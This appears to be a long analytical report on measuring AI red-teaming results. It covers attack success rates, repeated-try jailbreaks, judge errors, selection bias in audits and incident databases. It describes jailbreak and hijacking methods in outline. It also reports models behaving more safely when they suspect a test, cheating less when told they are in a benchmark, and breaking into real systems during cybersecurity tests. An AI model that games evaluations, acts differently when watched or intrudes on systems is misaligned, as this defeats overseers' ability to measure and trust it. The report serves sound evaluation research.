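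Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, examine this problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They begin with a clinical trial.

### What a success rate estimates

In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of patients on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the people in the trial. But a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about other patients and assuming that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost.

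Suppose the researchers had instead compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Adding more patients would not fix the comparison, because the two figures measure different things. Medical researchers would hardly make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that its equivalent is common in red-teaming studies.

Like a survival rate, an attack success rate is an estimate of something wider than the cases observed. Three choices determine what it estimates:

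- the success criterion, which defines what counts as a failure of the system;
- the distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it;
- the conditions, such as what attackers know, how many tries they get and how the system is set up.

One team testing the email assistant might count an attack as successful if a confidential message reaches an outsider, take its attack goals from real scams, and allow one email per attack. A team that allowed twenty emails per attack would be estimating a different quantity, even on the same assistant.

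CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows how much a result can depend on the attacks used. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they hadn't used during development. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The two rates are fair estimates for different attackers, the first for one who reuses old attacks and the second for one who has studied the model.

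Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which two-year and three-year survival are not. Measurement validity means that the rates measure those quantities.

Running the same test on two products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, a higher score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Identical tests aren't always necessary either. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French fairly requires different questions in each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

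### One try or many

If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The system is no weaker in the second case. In general, for a chance p on each of K tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Many studies use "attack success rate" to mean the share of goals that attackers achieved, however many attacks each goal took, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. For example, if testers try 20 times to achieve each of 100 goals and achieve 64 of them, they may report a rate of 64%, even if only about 5% of their 2,000 tries succeeded.

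Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a well-known comparison of two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient calculates a string of characters to add to the request. The original study reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But it used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for Generation Exploitation, and only a single response for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

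A repeat of the experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, using 100 harmful requests, 49 combinations of settings and 49 responses for each. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

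The two results are consistent because a higher temperature changed which requests could succeed. Many became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average. But a request whose chance rises from zero to 2% will succeed at least once in 49 tries about 63% of the time, so the best-of-49 rate went up.

Repeating a plain request many times can rival a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored under 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat plain repetition with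 the same number of tries.

The formula can't safely convert one kind of rate into the other, because it assumes every request has the same chance of success. Two email assistants might each fail on 5% of single tries. If every request has a 5% chance of working against the first, its best-of-20 rate will be 64%. If 5% of requests always work against the second and the rest never do, its rate will stay at 5% after 20 tries. Real systems seem to fall in between, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. In CAISI's tests on five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80% when each task was attempted 25 times instead of once.

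*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a better way to predict the success rate over many tries from only a few. Testers try each request a few times, fit a curve to how the chance of success varies between requests, and calculate the rate from that curve. The prediction depends on the curve's shape near zero, where the data are least informative. Five tries will usually all fail whether the chance of success is 0% or 1%, but over 200 independent tries, a 1% chance per try gives about an 87% chance of at least one success.

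*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, to measure how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 95% of the time would score 36% over 20 tries by this rule, and almost 100% by the usual one, where one success is enough. The right rule depends on the threat. A scammer who can send the email assistant a new message every hour needs only one success, while an attacker who will be caught after one failure needs the first try to work.

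An attack's developer can also choose the settings that produce the most flattering figure. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that papers often report an attack's best configuration and compare it with a single configuration of a rival. It proposes also reporting how far the best result is above the average, and the share of requests that at least one configuration can break. The second figure matters to defenders because an attack with a mediocre average may still break different requests each time somebody adjusts its settings.

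Test settings can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in layers of science fiction. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both were allowed five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. Rewriting also ran five parallel searches in the first comparison but only one in the second, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

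Readers can correct for different counting rules only if the testers kept the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### When the safer product looks worse

Two audits can use the same counting rule and still mislead when someone adds up their results. Suppose that two teams each make 1,000 attacks, one try per attack, on different products:

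| | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 272 of 1,000 (27.2%) |
| Product B | 36 of 900 (4%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

Product A is safer than product B against both kinds of attack, yet its overall failure rate is more than three times as high. This is because product A's testers mostly used indirect attacks, which work better on either product, while product B's testers mostly used direct ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The gap between the two kinds of attack is realistic, since indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones in the spring 2025 contest.

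The remedy is to apply the same mix of attacks to both products. With equal numbers of direct and indirect attacks, A would fail 16% of the time and B 22%. With nine direct attacks for every indirect one, as a buyer might expect, A would fail 4.8% of the time and B 7.6%. Because A is safer against each type, it has the lower failure rate under any shared mix. If each product had been safer against one type, which one failed less often overall would depend on the mix the buyer expects.

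This correction removes only recorded differences. If A's testers also wrote more skilful indirect attacks, the 30% and 40% aren't comparable either. If both teams kept only their totals, no one can make the correction.

The kind of harm tested, like the kind of attack, can change the rate of unsafe responses. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the average rate across the tested systems for ordinary harmful requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. A team that asked mainly about violent crimes would therefore report a much lower rate than one that asked mainly for sexual content, even if both tested the same system.

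The requests may differ in difficulty from topic to topic, so these results don't establish that the systems are weaker on sexual content. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such testing to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. Comparing topics makes more sense if testers draw the requests in each topic from what users actually send, because the rates then at least measure how often the product fails in practice.

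### Errors by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and it can make two kinds of error, missing real successes and counting failed attacks as successes. The expected result is:

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes counted + (1 − true rate) × share of failed attacks counted

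Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can create a difference between equally safe systems. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different errors on them:

| | True rate | Real successes counted | Failed attacks counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
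| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the judge is quicker to label its responses harmful. Judge errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose the true attack success rates are 10% for one system and 20% for another. If the judge counts 90% of real successes and 10% of failed attacks as successes on the safer system, but 80% of real successes and 2.5% of failed attacks on the other, both measured rates will be 18%.

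False alarms matter most for robust systems. If the true attack success rate is 0.3% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.3%, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes. Repeated tries make this worse. If the false alarms are independent and one flagged response counts as a failure, a perfectly safe system that gives 100 responses to each request will appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

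Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring eight jailbreaks on three small models with three different judges. The scores differed most for an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, scored the attack at 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A trained classifier scored it at 62.7%. A language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

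In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counted these as successes because the model hadn't refused, but an attacker would have gained nothing from them.

No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier found no successes for the science-fiction attack, while the language model put its success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so their results show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

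Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between products. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Testers can correct for these errors if they have people check a sample of responses from each product. Rearranging the formula gives:

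true rate = (measured rate − share of failed attacks counted) ÷ (share of real successes counted − share of failed attacks counted)

For system B above, that is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The sample must cover each product and each kind of attack separately, because a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem in that example. Sometimes it is better to leave a result out, as MLCommons did when it excluded one attack from its published results after finding a limitation in its evaluator.

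If a test's requests are harmless, a high score may mean only that the model is helpful, even if the judge scores every answer correctly. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' policies, but the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven arguably would, and answering the other two would not.

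### What meta-analysis can add

Meta-analysis is the standard method in medicine for combining the results of separate studies. It usually gives more weight to more precise studies, which tend to be the larger ones.

Suppose three teams run the same protocol on the same version of the email assistant, and their attacks succeed 7 times in 100, 16 times in 400 and 80 times in 1,600. The first team's result by itself is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The weighted average of all three is 4.8%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 6%. The extra attacks make the estimate more precise because all three teams were estimating the same quantity.

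Audits of different products may not share a single true success rate. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed on one product and 30 of 100 on another, a method that assumes a single rate will give the first audit more than 100 times the weight of the second and produce an average of 2.3%. That assumption is wrong here, because chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 2% and 30% in samples of this size.

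A random-effects analysis assumes instead that each study has its own true rate, and estimates both the average of those rates and how much they vary. It also weights the studies more equally, because even a huge audit of one product provides little information about the others. For these two products, a common version of the method gives an average of about 16%, which is a better summary of the pair but doesn't describe either product.

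More audits don't necessarily solve the problem. If ten products are each attacked 100 times, and five fail 2% of the time and five fail 40%, the average is 21%, but every product is 19 points away from it. Chance would typically move a single result by about 4 points, whereas the spread between products is about 20, so a random-effects analysis would correctly report large differences. But the usual version assumes that the true rates cluster around the average, and here none of them does. It would be more useful to ask what separates the two groups, such as whether the five weak products can all send mail without approval.

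An average can mislead even within a single product. CAISI's 57% average covered five tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often than average on some tasks and far less often on others. The data-theft task had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because a single success would do a lot of damage.

Most medical trials compare treated patients with a control group, so a meta-analysis can combine the differences found within each trial. If one hospital's patients are unusually ill, that affects both groups. An audit of one product has no control group, so a high success rate could come from an unusually skilled team or an unusually weak product. Teams could reduce this ambiguity by also attacking a common reference product and reporting how the two results differ.

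### Errors that every test shares

Combining tests averages out errors that vary from one test to another, but not an error that all the tests share. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, every test understates it by 4 points, and chance moves each result by about 5 more points in either direction. The average of 100 tests will almost certainly fall between 5% and 7%, which looks very precise but is still about 4 points too low.

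Models' awareness of being tested may cause such an error. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If models behave better when they suspect a test, every audit will make them look safer than they are.

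There is some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on tasks that include controlling a robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But tests can also understate how safely models act in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

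The error also doesn't necessarily cancel out when testers compare two models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment whose results it calls very tentative. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models therefore doubled from 23 points to 46.

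More realistic tests should help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness much more often in traditional evaluations than in real use. Rates in simulated deployments were closer, within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

### Claims that survive unlike tests

One well-documented successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because it doesn't involve measurement. The attack must still be judged correctly as a success, but a person can check a single case carefully.

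Different tests can also show that a weakness recurs. Suppose one team hijacks an email assistant with a hidden instruction in twenty minutes, and another needs a week and a different method to hijack a coding agent. Their success rates aren't comparable, but both products follow instructions from strangers. Because the methods differed, a quirk in one team's approach can't explain both results. The number of products with a confirmed case is the minimum number with the weakness, since a product with no finding may have had an easier test. To estimate the share of all products with the weakness, an analyst would also need to know how the testers chose which products to test.

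Rankings can be sound when the products faced the same attacks, with the same number of tries and a judge whose errors have been checked on each product. The gaps must also be too large to be easily explained by chance. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed against one product and 10 of 100 against another, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the products were equally safe. Only about 5% of the papers on jailbreak success rates reviewed in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) used statistical tests to check for this.

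A ranking holds only for the protocol that produced it, as the reversal between rewriting and DeepInception shows. But if a contest, a benchmark and a private audit test the same two products and all find the same one safer, a buyer has good reason to trust the order, even if the success rates in the three tests are 2%, 20% and 60%. If the tests disagree on the order, the buyer should find out which one is closest to the attacks the product will face.

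## How does the choice of what to test distort the patterns?

Even perfectly comparable audits cover only the products that someone chose to test. Their results omit flaws in all other products, as well as flaws that testers missed, didn't write down or couldn't publish. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones.

For a flaw that exists, the chance that the public will ever hear of it is:

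P(published) = P(tested) × P(found | tested) × P(recorded | found) × P(released | recorded)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(found | tested) is the chance that testers find the flaw if they test the product at all. Suppose that flaws in a famous email assistant and an obscure one have these chances:

| | Tested | Found, if tested | Recorded, if found | Released, if recorded | Published |
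|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous assistant | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 32.4% |
| Obscure assistant | 10% | 60% | 90% | 25% | 1.35% |

In an invented example where famous assistants and obscure ones each have 100 flaws, the public would hear of about 32 flaws in the famous ones and about one in the obscure ones. The two groups differ by at most a factor of nine at any single step, but by a factor of 24 overall. Real data show how uneven several of these steps are.

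### Risky products and new releases

Microsoft's red team decides what to look for by starting from possible harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, so they think testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste effort. That is sensible, but a table of successful attacks will then contain encoding attacks only on larger models. A reader of the table can't tell whether a small model resisted such attacks or nobody tried them.

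Microsoft also ranks uses by risk. According to its entry in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, staff must notify a central office of "sensitive uses", such as those that could affect people's physical safety or human rights, and take extra steps to govern them. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes pre-deployment reviews and red teaming of higher-risk uses and new releases. These releases include all the Phi models and each flagship model that joined the Azure OpenAI Service.

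Microsoft's red team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. That is about one operation for every 25 reviews, though the comparison is rough because the two periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products. Still, most of the reviewed products and features probably had no red-team operation of their own.

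Tying tests to releases affects what testers find as well as which products they examine. Suppose each day of testing has an independent 10% chance of uncovering a particular flaw. A team with 20 days before launch has an 88% chance of finding it, while a team with five days has a 41% chance. If companies hurry their most competitive products to market, those products may have fewer recorded flaws just because their testers had less time.

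A launch test also covers the product only as it was that week. If the email assistant gains a long-term memory six months later, the old audit can't show whether an attacker can poison it. Microsoft says its programme is moving from assessments at release toward continuous governance, which should help.

Testing before release can make two accurate records of the same product disagree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before deployment, which developers then fixed. Those problems belong in the audit of the early version, but not in a count of flaws in the released one. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of record could penalise a developer for inviting the testers in.

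### What testers can reach and recognise

Testers can find only what their access allows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026 under very different terms. What these reviews could find also depended on access, although they weren't attacks on products.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Another METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased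 models. A reviewer who has only the company's report can check its reasoning but will rarely find a problem that the company left out.

Testers' skills and languages also affect which harms they find. *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025) reported that the team's members spoke 17 languages, while a speech-recognition leaderboard that Microsoft helped launch covers 39 languages from Africa alone. A harmful answer in a language that no tester reads will probably go unnoticed, and the product may get a clean report as a result.

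Microsoft acknowledged this problem in July 2026, when its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explained that finding many of the riskiest failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team has in full. The company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and began recruiting outside specialists to join its tests. If this works, recorded failures in less-tested languages will rise, and a careless reader may conclude from the totals that the products have become worse.

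### Stopping at the first serious finding

One serious flaw may be enough to delay a launch, so testers have a reason to stop and report the first one they find. Suppose that 60 of 100 products obey instructions hidden in documents, and 60 open the company database with an administrator's key. The two flaws are independent, so 36 products have both. Testing for the first flaw takes an hour, while testing for the second takes a week.

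If the testers always try hidden instructions first and stop when they work, they will report that flaw in 60 products. They will find the key in only 24, because they look for it only in products that resisted hidden instructions. The first flaw will look two and a half times as common as the second, although the two are equally common. The flaws will also look mutually exclusive, because no report will list both.

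A second look at test records can find incidents that the first search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which a model had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

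Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. As far as anyone knows, then, the fast search had missed one of the four. Without the wider search, nobody could have known whether it had missed many more.

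### Effort goes to famous products

Money is one good reason for outside testers to choose well-known targets. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* reports on a contest with up to $5 million in rewards for flaws in Azure, Copilot, Microsoft 365 and other major services. Severe flaws could earn a 50% bonus, and the previous contest had paid out $1.6 million. A researcher with a free weekend stands to earn more by attacking Copilot than by attacking the email assistant of a company with no reward programme, even if the assistant is much easier to break. Attackers in contests also choose where to spend their time.

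Researchers who collect information about products face a similar choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use with little setup. It also had to have heavy search traffic or many GitHub followers, or come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain groups of prominent AI companies. The small company's email assistant would meet none of these criteria. Staufer and colleagues chose depth over breadth, and they warn that smaller agents may show different patterns.

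Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. These eight may have attracted more attention from people who look for flaws, so their records don't show that they are weaker than the other 22.

### Findings that nobody records properly

A blank in a record can mean either that the answer was no or that nobody asked. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic used the survey as part of its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of later evidence, but thought the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

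Counting untested attacks as passes could greatly understate the failure rate across a portfolio of audits. Suppose that 40 teams each test an email assistant, but only 10 try malicious attachments, and four of those 10 succeed. The failure rate among the assistants tested with attachments is 40%. A spreadsheet that treats every blank as a pass will show four failures in 40, or 10%.

Staufer and colleagues avoided this by using separate labels. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed something was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question didn't fit the product. The distinction matters a lot for safety, where they found no public information for 135 of 240 entries (56%), compared with 17% across the whole index.

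### Results that companies withhold

Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results. They found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents. Enterprise agents, which automate work inside businesses, were missing the largest share of safety information (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

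A product may have been tested even if no results were published. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm test its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. Agents with fuller disclosure also don't always have fewer problems. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, and Manus was among those with the least, yet both are among the eight agents listed as having incidents or concerns.

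Disclosure has also risen and then fallen. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that ten major developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 in the index's first edition, in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. It also found that companies tended to report evaluations, but often without enough detail or outside involvement for others to reproduce them.

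These averages also have a selection problem. In 2024, the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports. If the other five had averaged 20 points, the average for all 19 would have been about 48 instead of 58. Part of the rise and fall may therefore come from changes in which companies took part, rather than in how much they disclosed.

METR's work on Anthropic shows unusually clearly what the public doesn't see, because METR may disclose that the company has removed something. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

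The main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence METR used to decide whether 1.4 or 2 is nearer the truth.

Withholding details can also change how readers understand a result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section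 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

Redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. But this was a pilot with four companies, and developers willing to give METR access may differ from those that aren't.

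Researchers leave out results as well. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of automated methods for finding software flaws, warns that methods are more likely to be published if they improve on earlier ones. Anyone who reads only the published studies will probably overestimate how well these methods work.

### From 34% back to 13%

The effect of risk-based selection is easy to calculate when the true rates are known. Suppose a market has 1,000 AI products, of which 100 are high-risk and 900 are ordinary. If 40% of the high-risk products and 10% of the ordinary ones have a certain flaw, then 40 high-risk products and 90 ordinary ones have it, or 13% of the market.

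A red team with time for 100 tests examines 80 high-risk products and 20 ordinary ones. If it picks them at random within each group and misses nothing, it will find the flaw in about 32 of the high-risk products and two of the ordinary ones, or 34 of the 100. A headline that "a third of AI products have this flaw" would overstate the rate by a factor of more than two and a half, even though every test was accurate.

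The team can correct the total by giving each group its share of the market:

estimated rate = (0.1 × 32/80) + (0.9 × 2/20) = 4% + 9% = 13%

This recovers the right answer but makes it look more certain than it is. More than two thirds of the 13% comes from the ordinary group, where the team found only two flaws in 20 tests, so the 95% confidence interval for that group's rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Even if the high-risk rate were known exactly, the rate for the whole market could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%. One more flaw among the 20 ordinary products would have raised the estimate from 13% to 17.5%.

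Reweighting also works only if the tested products in each group resemble the untested ones. If the team chose its 20 ordinary products because their users had complained, the 10% isn't a fair estimate for the other 880. If the team had tested no ordinary products, it would have no result for that group to reweight.

### A link that isn't there

Selection can create a relationship between two things that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that 20% of the 1,000 products handle sensitive data and 20% have drawn a complaint from a customer, and that the two are independent:

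| | Complaint | No complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Handles sensitive data | 40 | 160 |
| Doesn't handle sensitive data | 160 | 640 |

The red team tests every product that handles sensitive data or has a complaint, 360 in total. Of the 200 that handle sensitive data, 40 (20%) have a complaint. All of the other 160 have one, because a product without sensitive data is tested only if it has a complaint.

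A manager who sees only the portfolio might conclude that developers who handle sensitive data are much more careful. In the full market, the complaint rate is 20% for products with and without sensitive data. Statisticians call this distortion collider bias, or Berkson's paradox. If complaints usually come from real flaws, products with sensitive data will also seem to have fewer flaws in the audits. More tests under the same rule won't help, because the rule excludes the 640 products needed to correct the error.

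The AI Agent Index could mislead a careless reader in this way, since an agent needed to meet only one of the three criteria for importance to be included. An agent with little search traffic could qualify only if its developer was valuable or prominent. Obscure agents in the index will therefore tend to come from powerful companies, even if most obscure agents elsewhere come from small ones. Staufer and colleagues don't make this mistake, but someone who reuses their data might.

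### Why test the riskiest products first?

None of this makes risk-based selection a bad way to choose tests. A red team exists mainly to find flaws so that someone can fix them, and it finds more of them where they are common. In the market of 1,000 products, the choice of what to test has these results:

| High-risk products tested | Ordinary products tested | Flawed products found, on average | 95% interval for the ordinary flaw rate, if 10% of those tested have it |
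|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 34 | 1–32% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 3–22% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 5–18% |

The bottom row shows what a simple random sample of 100 products would contain on average. Testing that sample gives the best estimate for ordinary products but finds 21 fewer flawed products than the top row. The flaws it misses are also likely to matter more, since a leak from a hospital's assistant usually does more harm than a leak from a bowling club's. A company that moved its red team to random sampling to publish better statistics would probably leave its customers less safe.

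The 34% correctly describes what the team found among mostly high-risk products, but reading it as the share of all products with the flaw is a mistake.

But this defence assumes that the team can tell which products are high-risk before testing them, and that judgement may be wrong. If the team never tests ordinary products, it will never find out whether any of them are as flawed as the high-risk ones. A few tests outside the high-risk group are worth running partly because they check the team's judgement.

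### A register, a random sample and a log

The easiest remedy is a register of every product, including untested ones. For each product, a company could list its risk group and the date and version of its last test, or the reason it hasn't been tested. The register would provide the weights for the 13% calculation. It would also expose the false link between complaints and sensitive data, because the company can look up both facts for all 1,000 products without testing any.

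To learn about flaws in the products it usually skips, the company needs to test a small random sample of them. Choosing whichever products are convenient would bring back the original problem. If 20 tests find nothing, the flaw rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. If 60 tests find nothing, that upper limit falls to about 5%. A small sample is therefore enough to check whether a flaw is rampant among ordinary products, but showing that it is rare takes a larger one.

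Some tests in the sample can be smaller than a full red-team operation. Majumdar and colleagues recommend treating red teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation. A company could run a short standard test on all its products, then do most of its full audits on the riskiest products and the rest on a few chosen at random.

Random selection doesn't help with flaws that testers miss. To account for those, the company needs a log of testing effort and failed attacks. "No flaw found" is much stronger evidence after 40 hours of testing in six languages than after an hour in English. A second team could also retest some products without seeing the first team's results. If the second team finds ten flaws and the first had found six of those ten, the first team's detection rate is about 60%, or lower if the two teams share blind spots.

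Withheld results are harder to deal with because companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and Anthropic didn't want to help its competitors. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. She adds that AI companies rarely make the kind of structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute.

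As a compromise, a company could report that its testers recorded 30 findings, that it is withholding 12, and that three of those 12 are serious, without explaining how any of the attacks work. Outsiders still couldn't check the withheld findings, but they could include them in the total.

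## What do AI incident databases show that red teaming does not?

AI incident databases record incidents, which are events in actual use where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A red team can show that the email assistant would forward a confidential message to a stranger, but not whether a stranger has ever made it do so. Most entries in the public databases begin with a news story, so these databases have selection effects of their own.

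### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) indexes harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors file all reports of the same event under one number. They also search for older cases they missed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents. By March 2026, the database held 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By late November, the AIID's *Large language model developers* page listed an Incident 1836.

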